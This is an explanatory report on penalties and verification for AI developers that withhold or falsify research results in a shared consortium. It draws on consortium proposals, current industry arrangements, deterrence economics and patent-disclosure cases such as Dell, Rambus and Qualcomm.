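# Penalties for withholding or falsifying AI research results in a shared consortium, and how such claims can be verified

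## Research-sharing consortia and the ways members can break their duties

An AI research consortium is a group of competing developers, or of states, that agree to share specified AI research results under common rules. The central rule is the disclosure duty, which sets which results a member must share, with whom and by when. A member can break that duty by withholding a covered result or by reporting something false. As of 4 December 2026, no known AI consortium has both a binding duty to share breakthroughs and a schedule of penalties. However, researchers have proposed designs that come close, and during 2026 the largest American developers began to set up looser arrangements that face some of the same problems. Enforcing a binding disclosure duty depends on whether outsiders can detect breaches and whether the penalties are large enough to deter them.

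### What there is to share

A developer makes an AI model in a training run. Specialised chips process enormous quantities of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without having paid for the training run, so a duty to share weights would amount to handing over the finished product. Sharing them would also create more places where they could be stolen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that keeping weights from determined states may be impossible without government help. Rivals would more plausibly share methods and test results than weights.

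Compute is the processing work that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetical steps such as additions or multiplications. Rule-makers like compute because it leaves physical traces such as chips, data centres and cloud contracts. Methods leave far fewer traces, and a better training algorithm may fit on a few pages. Because such an algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, researchers also use "effective compute", a measure that credits a training run for efficient algorithms as well as for raw operations. A more efficient algorithm is a good example of a breakthrough that a member would want to keep to itself despite the consortium wanting it shared.

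A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. OpenAI's o1 model scored 2% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and its successor o3 scored 25% a few months later (newer models score much higher). Each score is a capability claim, a statement about what a model can do. A safety claim is a statement that a model, or the way its developer trains and uses it, keeps a stated risk below a stated level. Verification means someone other than the claimant checks whether a specific claim is true.

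### Three designs for a consortium

In the most drastic design, which would end competition at the frontier, one highly secure facility would have the sole right to develop advanced AI. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a treaty to establish this arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. A moratorium would forbid training runs above a compute threshold everywhere else. They suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, one hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report to the government. They also sketch a version with two thresholds, in which training runs above the lower one would be subject to monitoring, reporting and regular audits, and those above the higher one would be prohibited by default.

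Each signatory state would require its cloud computing providers to block oversized training runs, and the signatories would verify one another's enforcement. If a signatory failed to comply, the others could deny it AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment, as they would deny them to states outside the treaty. Individual scientists would be bound by non-disclosure agreements and could go to prison for breaking them. Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave out the detailed rules that a ban would need.

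Under MAGIC, members would share the benefits of research more freely than the research itself. The facility would vet its work before passing it on, even to researchers from signatory countries, because a technique for getting the same capability out of a smaller model could make the largest existing models much stronger if it spread. The main breach to guard against is therefore a hidden training run outside the facility, but withholding a research result could make such a run easier. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that compute is a useful proxy for capability only while algorithms improve slowly. A state whose scientists had secretly found a far more efficient algorithm could build an advanced model while staying under the compute threshold. They propose lowering the threshold over time, which works only if somebody learns of the algorithm.

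When a single centralised project puts frontier development inside one organisation, the duty to share becomes a duty to report upwards. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a case where the US government takes direct control, without arguing that it should. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor or a model showed a capability on a list written in advance. For the growth factor, she points to AI companies' safety frameworks, which at the time called for new tests at every twofold (OpenAI), fourfold (Anthropic) or sixfold (Google DeepMind) increase.

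The reports would go to the project's leadership, an internal audit team and a separate risk-monitoring team, and a board with authority from Congress could refuse permission to train the next model. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the threshold for halting work. This makes sense for any disclosure duty, since a team that can report early without stopping its own project has less reason to stay silent. It still has some reason, because the people who first see a dangerous capability are the ones whose work it might stop.

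The third design is a club of competitors, whose members keep their own models, investors and trade secrets and pool only what the rules list. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for something similar when they say MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction, though with some loss of security and control. A club has no treaty monopoly or common employer to back its rules, so its members would have to agree on the list of covered results, the deadline for sharing them, the inspectors' access, the panel that decides disputes and the penalty. A member that withholds results gains a lead over the companies whose results it receives. The club is the hardest of these designs to police, but it is also the closest to what the companies are now attempting.

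### What exists in December 2026

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on industry standards and the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it in July 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Forum has no publicly known schedule of penalties for members that withhold results.

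The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) stems from a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published that same month. He wanted a testing body modelled on FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator. It would be funded by industry, backed by the US government and run by a board with a majority of independent experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

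Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had wanted a federal role. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and that nobody has set out the new body's enforcement powers. The lack of a federal role is a serious loss because the final sanction in Hassabis's version was exclusion from the American market, which a private body cannot impose on its own.

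The fullest account of SAFA's intended work comes from 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided how membership would work or whether SAFA should run tests itself, which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. They expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Some in the industry fear that SAFA would create a barrier to entry, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel". As of 4 December 2026, there was no reliable report that SAFA had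 launched. Nothing in the reported plan would oblige members to share research breakthroughs.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is already in place, is even weaker as a sharing agreement. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and appoint an independent committee of its own board to receive the reports. The only collective commitment is to meet regularly on safety standards and best practices. The auditors' findings go to the board of the company under audit, with no duty to share them with the other signatories.

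The Accord contains no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump himself called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later (The Tribune, *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*).

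On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies added deadlines to the Accord, which CNA (2026) lists from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines let outsiders see whether a company is late, but they do not change the Accord's legal status. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still calls it "nonbinding".

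| Arrangement | What members share | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (proposal, 2023) | Benefits of the joint facility's work; research only after vetting | Signatory states check one another; cloud companies block large training runs | Loss of access to AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| Single US government project (proposal, 2025) | Reports from technical teams to the leadership | Internal audit team, risk-monitoring team, board | The board can refuse approval for the next model |
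| Club of competitors (general design) | Whatever results the disclosure duty lists | Open: members would have to appoint a checker | Open: members would have to agree on penalties |
| Frontier Model Forum (operating) | Work on frontier safety and standards | No publicly known checker of members' research reports | No publicly known schedule of penalties |
| SAFA (planned, no reliable report of a launch) | Probably models for testing, and incident reports | Outside testers and accredited auditors; SAFA's own testing role undecided | Not set out |
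| White House Accord (signed, voluntary) | Discussion of standards and best practices | Each company's internal team, external auditor and board committee | No penalty |

### Four kinds of breach

Suppose a consortium of competitors adopts a disclosure duty, and one member discovers a training method that reaches the usual benchmark scores with half the compute. The simplest breach is withholding, where the member files no report and uses the method in its next model.

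Delay is harder to judge. A member might report a method fully and accurately, but eleven months after discovering it, when its own product is already on sale. By then the other members have lost most of the report's value. A duty to report doesn't cover this unless it has a deadline, and the deadline needs a starting point, which might be the first promising experiment or the moment when the researchers are confident of the result. How quickly a report can reasonably arrive also depends on the channel. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A dangerous capability might need to be reported that quickly, while a new training method could probably wait some weeks.

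A member might invent or alter a result, for example by reporting a benchmark score of 71% when its own records show 58%, or by describing a safety test it never ran. Either report contradicts the facts, and an inspector with access to the member's records can check the report against them.

Selective reporting misleads by leaving out results, even though every reported figure is accurate. A member might run five safety tests, pass four and report only those four. Or it might run the same benchmark twenty times under different settings and submit the best score as though it were typical. Checking the reported numbers won't reveal the omission, so an inspector needs a record of every test the member ran.

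Inventing results and reporting them selectively both count as falsification if the member acts knowingly or recklessly. An honest mistake does not, though a member that finds its mistake and leaves the report uncorrected is closer to recklessness. Withholding and falsification can also overlap. If the rules require members to share every safety test, a member that misleadingly leaves one out of its report has done both, and the drafters would have to decide whether that is one offence or two.

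### Claims that are too high and claims that are too low

Developers can falsely overstate or understate their capabilities, and overstatement is the more familiar problem. A developer that looks stronger than it is can attract staff and investors, and inside a consortium it can ask for more influence over the rules or better terms in exchange for its results. Official testing may add to the temptation. Hassabis expects developers to want the "frontier" label, and told the news site Axios that it would be a "prestige kind of asset", according to TechCentral. If he is right, a company just below the frontier has a motive to claim that it has reached it.

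A member may understate its results to hide a lead, so that rivals neither hurry to catch up nor ask for the method behind it. It may also do so to stay below a threshold at which safety duties begin. SAFA's planners intend to set benchmarks to determine which models need assessment, and a model that scores just below the threshold would avoid assessment. Hassabis's proposal exempts start-ups and academic systems, which creates a similar boundary.

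A proposal from November 2026 would strengthen this second motive. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. His main measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 8 means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the agreed limit were 8, a developer whose model had reached 7.8 would have good reason to report 8.1, because reporting the true figure would oblige it to stop.

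A company could have reason to overstate a figure to its investors and understate it to the consortium in the same month. A checker who looks only for exaggeration would miss the understatement.

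## Why a member would withhold, and how large a penalty must be

Suppose two developers in a consortium each make one breakthrough in a round of research. Say that receiving the other's breakthrough is worth $300 million to a developer, and that sharing its own costs it $200 million because its rival catches up. If both share, each comes out $100 million ahead. If neither shares, neither gains or loses anything. If only one shares, it loses $200 million while the other gains $300 million.

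Each developer is $200 million better off withholding, whatever the other does. But if both withhold, both miss out on the $100 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation remains in a larger consortium, because a member that withholds from nine others still receives their nine results until somebody finds out. To change a member's choice, the consortium has to make withholding cost at least $200 million on average, or make sharing pay better.

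### Would researchers share without a penalty?

Academic scientists also compete, but they mostly share their results. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) cites survey evidence that over 90% of scientists recognise a norm of sharing their findings widely, which the sociologist Robert Merton called the "communist" norm. This norm partly conflicts with the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to the first person to publish it. The rule rewards scientists for publishing finished discoveries quickly, but also for keeping half-finished work secret from rivals.

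In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, Strevens (2017) argues that self-interested scientists would still be willing to sign a contract to share everything. *Openness Norms in AGI Development*, an online essay that applies the academic models to AI, sets out his reasoning. Strevens distinguishes a research programme's chance of ever making the discovery from its chance of making it first if a rival programme would make it too. Sharing raises every programme's chance of making the discovery. Under his assumptions, it doesn't change each programme's odds of being first when two would both succeed.

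Suppose two programmes each have an independent 50% chance of eventually making a discovery, and are equally likely to be first if both would succeed. Each then has a 37.5% chance of winning the credit, and there is a 25% chance that nobody makes the discovery. If sharing results raises both programmes' chances of success to 70%, each one's chance of winning the credit rises to 45.5%, and the chance that nobody succeeds falls to 9%. Both programmes should therefore be willing to sign a sharing agreement.

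Strevens's contract needs enforcement because, once the others have signed, a scientist still does better by secretly holding back. Heesen disagrees because he thinks credit alone often gives scientists enough reason to share, provided they can claim it for intermediate results.

In his model, which he calls the Intermediate Results Game, scientists race through the stages of a project. Whoever completes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and start on the next stage alone. Suppose two equally fast scientists are working on a project with two equally hard stages, each worth 16 points. A scientist who finishes the first stage and publishes it gets 16 points and an even chance of the other 16, for an average of 24. If she withholds it, she has a 50% chance of finishing the whole project before her rival completes the first stage, which would earn her all 32 points.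 Otherwise her rival publishes the first stage, and she has an even chance of the last 16 points. Withholding earns her an average of 20 points, so she should publish.

The answer changes if the second stage takes only a third as long as the first. Her chance of finishing the project before her rival completes the first stage rises to 75%, and her expected credit from withholding to 26. In Heesen's example with these numbers, both scientists withhold.

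Heesen's general condition, Proportional Credit, requires each stage to earn at least as much credit, relative to the time it takes, as any later stage. He proves that when this holds, rational scientists who want credit will share every stage they complete, even if they cannot see how far their rivals have got. He accepts that the condition can fail when the person who "puts it all together" gets an especially large share of the credit.

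The argument also covers only results substantial enough to publish. Strevens objects that raw data and details of experimental methods would stay hidden, and Heesen replies that scientists share far less of such material in practice anyway. This gap matters for a consortium because a company could announce a new training method and withhold the details that make it work.

### Paying members to share

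Companies want profits more than academic credit, so a consortium might pay for disclosure directly. Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington studied how to do this in *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (1991), which considers firms that share knowledge first and then compete. One example they had in mind was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American joint venture formed in 1982, whose founders at first hesitated to send it their best researchers.

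In this model, each firm privately learns how much it knows and decides how much to reveal. The firms then run separate research projects, each of which either produces a fixed innovation or fails, before competing in the market. The firm that reveals the most becomes the leader and can use its own innovation freely. Any other firm that profits from the innovation owes the leader a licence fee.

The best version adds an entry fee, which the other firms pay the leader before they start their own research. Bhattacharya and colleagues set this fee equal to each entrant's expected profit, so the leader collects the full value of the knowledge it shares. If the leader can also limit the number of entrants, every firm has reason to reveal everything it knows.

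Antitrust law may forbid entry fees, or the other firms may lack the money to pay them. Licence fees alone can still secure full disclosure when success is likely. With five firms, for example, the fees guarantee it if each firm would have at least a 20% chance of success even with the lowest level of knowledge. They can fail when superior knowledge is rare and valuable, as breakthroughs tend to be. The best-informed firm can then reveal slightly more than the minimum, qualify as leader and keep the rest to itself.

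The model also leaves out much of the verification problem. In it, firms can conceal knowledge but can't exaggerate it, because others can check at no cost whatever they reveal. An AI consortium that paid for disclosures it couldn't check would encourage members to inflate their results.

A member's willingness to license its results may change as a project advances. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) models two firms working through a series of equally difficult steps, where the firm in front can license its latest step to the one behind. If the market allows both to earn reasonable profits, the incentive to share falls steadily as they approach a finished product. If the market is close to winner-take-all, the incentive may be weakest early on, because a firm that falls behind will drop out unless the leader shares with it.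 The stage at which a consortium most needs enforcement therefore depends on how many AI developers its members expect the market to support.

### When a lead compounds

A lead compounds when it makes the next advance easier, for example when a better model speeds up research on its successor. The arguments for voluntary sharing all weaken in that case.

Strevens's result requires that sharing doesn't speed up one programme much more than another. Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of success and its rival 30%, and the leader would win 80% of the races in which both would succeed. The leader's overall chance of winning is about 85%. Now suppose sharing raises the rival's chance of success to 80% and the leader's only to 95%, and cuts the leader's share of those races to 60%. The leader's overall chance of winning falls to about 65%, so it wouldn't sign a sharing agreement.

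*Openness Norms in AGI Development* expresses doubt that a member would sign even before anyone knew who the leader would be, because people who run successful research groups tend to believe that their own chances of leading are better than average.

Heesen's condition fails for a different reason. The essay argues that most of the value in developing AGI would probably come near the end, so later stages would earn far more than their difficulty justified. His model also assumes that each scientist's speed at each stage is fixed, so it understates the value of secrecy if a withheld method would make its owner faster at every later stage.

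The joint-venture model depends on the innovation having a fixed value that everyone knows in advance, and on members sharing only once. If a breakthrough could decide who leads the industry for years, the other members may not be able to afford the price that the member holding it would want.

*Openness Norms in AGI Development* concludes that developers are unlikely to share everything, but that a contract to share only safety-relevant information would suit them all. This seems reasonable for findings such as a new way to misuse a model, since sharing them would help a rival's safety work but do little for its product. But the essay concedes that a developer might break even this contract when a safety result would also make a rival's model more capable. A consortium that wants its members to share training methods as well as safety findings should expect to need penalties.

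### The basic deterrence condition

The standard way to calculate a penalty comes from the economist Gary Becker. In an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from the alternatives. Let G be what a member gains by withholding, p the probability that it is caught and penalised, and F the penalty. If the member cares only about the average outcome, withholding is worth G − pF to it. It has no reason to withhold if

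pF ≥ G, or equivalently F ≥ G/p.

For example, if withholding is worth $500 million and the chance of a penalty is 10%, F must be at least $5 billion. F is the total the member must lose when caught, so if the consortium takes back the $500 million gain, the additional fine can be $4.5 billion.

The probability p depends on detection, a finding of breach and collection of the penalty. If investigators notice 40% of withheld results, a panel finds a breach in half of those cases and the consortium collects half of the penalties, p is only 10%. Doubling any one of these rates would halve the required penalty.

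Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use the same condition for when someone offends, but they recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by p. This fine deters acts that cause more harm than benefit and allows those whose benefit is larger. Suppose withholding gains a member $500 million and costs the others $300 million. With p at 10%, the fine would be $3 billion, but the expected fine would be only $300 million, so the member would withhold. A consortium probably shouldn't accept that outcome, even if an economist might, because the other members would have less reason to keep sharing. Polinsky and Shavell note that if society gives no weight to offenders' gains, it would want stronger and possibly complete deterrence, which points to a penalty based on G.

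The consortium may know the other members' losses better than the offender's gain. It is then reasonable to base the penalty on those losses instead of the gain, as long as they are at least as large.

Attitudes to risk also affect the calculation. Becker shows that raising p by a given percentage deters risk-seeking offenders more than raising F by the same percentage, while the reverse holds for risk-averse offenders. A developer that expects to lose the race may be willing to gamble, so better detection might deter it more than a larger fine.

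### The monthly version

A single probability is awkward when a member can withhold a result for months or years. Suppose instead that withholding earns v each month until the consortium discovers it, and that the chance of discovery is h each month. Over T months, the chance of being caught is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

The member's expected earnings are this chance multiplied by v/h, since it keeps earning only if it has escaped so far. Its expected penalty is the same chance multiplied by F. The chance of being caught appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

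F ≥ v/h.

The required penalty is therefore the same however long the lead lasts. For example, if v is $100 million a month and h is 5% a month, F must be at least $2 billion. At that penalty, a member that withholds for a year has a 46% chance of being caught, and its expected earnings and expected penalty are both about $919 million. Over three years, the chance rises to 84%, and both amounts rise to about $1.68 billion.

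With a 5% monthly chance of discovery, a member that never stopped withholding would go undetected for 20 months on average. At $100 million a month, it would earn $2 billion in that time, so the penalty must take away that much. The table keeps v at $100 million and changes only the rate of discovery.

| Monthly chance of discovery | Average time to discovery | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 months | $10 billion |
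| 5% | 20 months | $2 billion |
| 10% | 10 months | $1 billion |
| 25% | 4 months | $400 million |

The formula assumes that the penalty follows promptly after discovery. A panel that takes two years to decide would need to add interest to the penalty. The formula also assumes that the risk of discovery ends when the member stops withholding. If investigators could still find the breach in old records, a smaller penalty would be enough.

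### Leads too valuable and members too poor

The monthly formula breaks down when a lead compounds, because v doesn't stay constant. If the monthly earnings grow at a rate g, the penalty needed to deter a member that plans to withhold indefinitely is

F ≥ v / [1 − (1 − h)(1 + g)].

If withholding initially earns a member $100 million a month and carries a 5% chance of discovery each month, earnings growth of 3% a month raises the minimum penalty from $2 billion to about $4.7 billion. Growth of 5% raises it to $40 billion. Above about 5.3%, no fixed penalty is large enough, because earnings grow faster than the chance of staying undiscovered falls. The consortium could instead tie the penalty to the member's latest monthly earnings, so that it would rise with them for as long as the member could pay.

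Often a member couldn't pay a large enough fine. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine can't exceed what the offender owns, so an offender with too little wealth will be deterred too little. If a start-up has $1.5 billion in assets and a 10% chance of being penalised, a fine wouldn't deter it from withholding a result when doing so would gain it more than $150 million. To deter it from taking a $500 million gain, the consortium would need to raise that chance to at least one third.

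Detection is expensive, while raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker's model suggests catching few offenders and punishing them heavily. Polinsky and Shavell show that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to fine them everything they have. They also give reasons why real enforcers should set lower fines. Juries may be less willing to convict when the punishment is extreme, and offenders may work harder to avoid detection. If doubling a penalty makes a panel half as likely to impose it, the consortium gains no deterrence.

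The largest developers can pay more, but they may also have more to gain. If a member expected one breakthrough to bring it $1 trillion and p were 10%, deterring it would take a $10 trillion penalty, which nobody could collect. The consortium would instead have to discover the breach early and reduce G, for example by forcing the member to hand over the method before the member had built much on it.

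### When inspectors choose how hard to look

So far p and h have been fixed, but they depend on the inspectors. Inspections cost money, and inspectors who never find a breach will be under pressure to inspect less. If they stop, withholding becomes safe. Game theorists call this the inspection game.

Suppose an inspection costs $2 million and has a 50% chance of finding a withheld result, and finding one is worth $40 million to the consortium. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance that a member is withholding is at least 10%, since 10% × 50% × $40 million is $2 million. A member that would gain $500 million by withholding and faces a $5 billion penalty if caught will withhold if the chance of an inspection is below 20%, since 20% × 50% × $5 billion is $500 million. The only stable outcome is for members to withhold 10% of the time and inspectors to inspect 20% of the time.

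If the penalty doubles to $10 billion, inspectors need to inspect only 10% of the time to make members indifferent between withholding and sharing. They cut back to that rate, and members still withhold 10% of the time. The larger penalty lowers inspection costs but doesn't reduce breaches. Cheaper or more accurate inspections would reduce breaches, because they make inspecting worthwhile even when breaches are rare.

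A better solution is for the consortium to commit to an inspection rate in advance and pay for it from a budget that inspectors can't reduce. If it credibly promises to inspect slightly more than 20% of the time, the original $5 billion penalty is enough to make members comply. The consortium has to keep inspecting at that rate even after several years in which inspectors find nothing and members start to question the expense.

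### Exclusion, and punishing the innocent

If a consortium can't collect large fines, it can exclude members that break the rules from future sharing. In the opening example, a member that shares gains $100 million a round. Suppose each round's benefit counts for 95% as much as the previous round's, because later money is worth less and the consortium may not last. Future rounds are worth $1.9 billion to the member, so exclusion works like a fine of that size. Withholding gains the member $200 million in a round, so exclusion deters withholding if the chance of being caught is at least about 10.5% in each round.

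Exclusion works less well near the end of a race. If a member expects the arrangement to collapse soon, so that each round counts for only 80% as much as the previous one, future sharing is worth $400 million and the required chance of detection rises to 50%. Exclusion may not deter a member far ahead of the others at all, because the members with the most valuable breakthroughs have the least to lose from it. If the others' results are worth only $210 million a round to the leading member, instead of $300 million, it gains just $10 million a round from membership. Its future rounds are then worth $190 million, which is less than it gains by withholding once, so it would profit from withholding even if it were certain to be caught.

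The consortium also has to decide when to punish. It may see only indirect signs of a breach, such as a sudden improvement in a member's models that its reports don't explain, and honest members will sometimes produce the same signs. The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem among cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Cartel members agree to limit production to keep prices high, but each can secretly produce more. When the market price falls, the other members can't tell whether someone has cheated or demand is weak.

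In Green and Porter's model, the firms in a cartel agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period before cooperating again. The threat is strong enough that nobody cheats, so every firm can infer that a low price came from weak demand. They must still carry out the punishment, because if they forgave low prices, cheating would become profitable and the cartel would fall apart.

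False alarms could stop an AI consortium from sharing for much of the time. Take the original sharing game, with each round counting for 95% of the previous one. Suppose a suspicious sign appears in 5% of rounds when everyone shares and 35% of rounds when one member withholds, and the consortium responds to each sign by suspending all sharing. Each suspension would need to last 15 rounds to deter withholding. False alarms would come on average once in every 20 rounds of sharing, so a consortium whose members were all honest would be suspended about 43% of the time.

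If better monitoring cut false alarms to 1% of rounds, an eight-round suspension would be enough, and the consortium would be suspended only about 7% of the time.

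## Defining what members must disclose

The condition F ≥ G/p assumes that a panel can tell whether a member broke the rules. In the earlier example, the panel found a breach in half of the cases it heard, and the chance of a penalty was 10%. If a vague disclosure duty meant the panel found a breach in only 2% of cases, the chance of a penalty would fall to 0.4%, and deterring a $500 million gain would take a penalty of $125 billion instead of $5 billion. Rewriting the duty to make it clear would be far easier than imposing a penalty that large.

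Technical standards bodies have dealt with this problem for decades. Their members, who are often competitors, agree on a common design so that their products work together. A member that secretly holds a patent on part of the design can wait until the others have built products around it and then demand royalties, a practice lawyers call patent hold-up. Many standards bodies therefore require members to disclose relevant patents before a standard is adopted. The success of these rules has depended heavily on their wording.

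### Dell: a signed answer to a specific question

The US Federal Trade Commission polices unfair competition, and its complaint *In the Matter of Dell Computer Corporation* (1996) alleges that the computer maker failed to disclose a patent to a standards group. According to the complaint, Dell joined the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA) in February 1992, when VESA was about to design the VL-bus, a connection between a computer's processor and devices such as its screen and disk drive. Dell already had a patent that, it later claimed, covered the slot for VL-bus cards, but it didn't tell the committee. When VESA asked members to approve the design, a Dell representative twice certified in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, it infringed no Dell patent. Over the next eight months, manufacturers sold more than 1.4 million computers with the VL-bus. Dell then told some of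 them that they were violating its "exclusive rights".

Dell settled without admitting to breaking the law. The settlement order, in the FTC's *Dell Computer Corporation*, barred Dell from enforcing the patent against anyone using the VL-bus. For ten years, the order also barred Dell from enforcing any patent against users of an industry standard if it had intentionally failed to disclose that patent when the standards body asked in writing.

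VESA had asked a specific question and kept Dell's signed answers, which made the alleged breach much easier to identify. An AI consortium could copy this by having a named research officer at each member certify every quarter that the member has reported everything it should, so a member that withheld a result would also have to sign a false statement.

The words "to the best of his knowledge" leave a gap, because a company can send a representative who knows little. The FTC noted VESA's view that members had a good-faith duty to look for conflicting patents. Critics thought the case might impose too great a duty to search, according to Balto's *FTC v. RAMBUS* (2002). A consortium can avoid that argument by specifying the search, for example by requiring the officer to ask the head of every research team and keep the replies.

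### Rambus: a policy with no clear limits

Rambus designs computer memory and makes its money by licensing patents. From February 1992 to June 1996 it belonged to JEDEC, a body that sets standards for memory chips. It showed the JEDEC committee one patent but none of its pending applications. In late 2000 it sued the chipmaker Infineon for infringing later patents that stemmed from the same original application. Infineon replied that Rambus had committed fraud by hiding its applications from JEDEC, and a jury found that it had done so for both the SDRAM memory standard and its successor, DDR.

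The trial judge set aside the verdict on DDR, and an appeals court, the Federal Circuit, set aside the rest in *Rambus Inc v. Infineon Technologies Ag* (2003), with one of the three judges dissenting. The majority complained of a "staggering lack of defining details" in JEDEC's policy and had to work out the duty to disclose partly from how members said they understood the policy. It concluded that a member had to disclose a patent claim only if a reasonable competitor would expect to need a licence to that claim in order to follow the standard, and only once formal work on that standard had begun.

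The majority found no adequate evidence that Rambus's pending claims met this test for SDRAM. Formal work on DDR began in December 1996, six months after Rambus left. Rambus had believed that its applications covered SDRAM, and had tried to make them do so, but the majority held that its beliefs were irrelevant because the duty was objective. An objective test also binds a member that sincerely but unreasonably believes a patent is unrelated. An AI consortium should likewise base its disclosure duty on measurements, since a member could always say that it hadn't thought a result important.

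The FTC brought its own case against Rambus. In 2007 it capped the company's royalties for three years and barred it from collecting any after that on products that followed the standards. A different appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, set that order aside in 2008, in an opinion available from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. The FTC had concluded that, if Rambus had disclosed its patents, JEDEC would have either chosen other technologies or demanded a promise of reasonable fees. The judges held that losing the chance to demand such a promise wasn't in itself an antitrust harm, and that the FTC hadn't shown JEDEC lost anything more.

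They also doubted that competitors would have accepted a vague duty to share trade secrets and unfinished work. A consortium that wants members to share unfinished work should therefore say so explicitly. It should also treat failure to report as a breach in itself, so that nobody has to prove what the other members would have done with the result.

### Qualcomm: losing the right to enforce a patent

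In late 2001 two international standards bodies set up the Joint Video Team to write a standard for compressing video, which became H.264. Qualcomm took part but didn't disclose two of its patents before the standard came out in May 2003. In 2005 it sued Broadcom for infringing the two patents by making products that followed H.264. Qualcomm insisted that it had played no part in the team's work before publication, until one of its witnesses revealed near the end of the trial that she had relevant emails. The company produced 21 emails that day and more than 200,000 pages after the trial.

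The team's written policy "encouraged" members to disclose patents as soon as possible, on a "best effort basis". In *Qualcomm v Broadcom* (2008), the Federal Circuit nevertheless upheld the finding that Qualcomm had broken its duty to disclose. The judges read "encouraged" as referring to how quickly members should disclose, and Qualcomm had presented no evidence of any effort to do so. The parent bodies' rules also required disclosure, and other participants treated it as compulsory. Qualcomm argued that its patents couldn't have been necessary for the standard because the jury had found no infringement. The judges replied that the duty covered any patent that "reasonably might be necessary", even if it later proved not to be.

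The trial judge had made the patents unenforceable against everyone. The appeals court limited this to products that follow H.264, because the remedy had to fit the breach. Qualcomm also had to pay Broadcom's legal fees. It lost under a policy that was hardly clearer than JEDEC's, but the evidence against it was unusually strong. A company that made a token search would have had a better defence, so an AI consortium should write "must" instead of asking for best efforts.

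In these patent disputes, a hidden patent usually comes to light eventually, because a company has to reveal it before collecting royalties on it. But a developer in an AI consortium can profit from a hidden training method for years without telling anyone. Losing the right to enforce the method wouldn't hurt the developer either, because its profits don't depend on enforcement.

### The parts of a workable clause

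In the Rambus case, the Federal Circuit said that a policy should define "what, when, how, and to whom" members must disclose. An AI consortium's clause could list training methods, model designs, data preparation methods, and safety findings, while excluding weights and product plans, because "breakthrough" is too vague. It should also require enough detail for a competent team at another member to reproduce the result.

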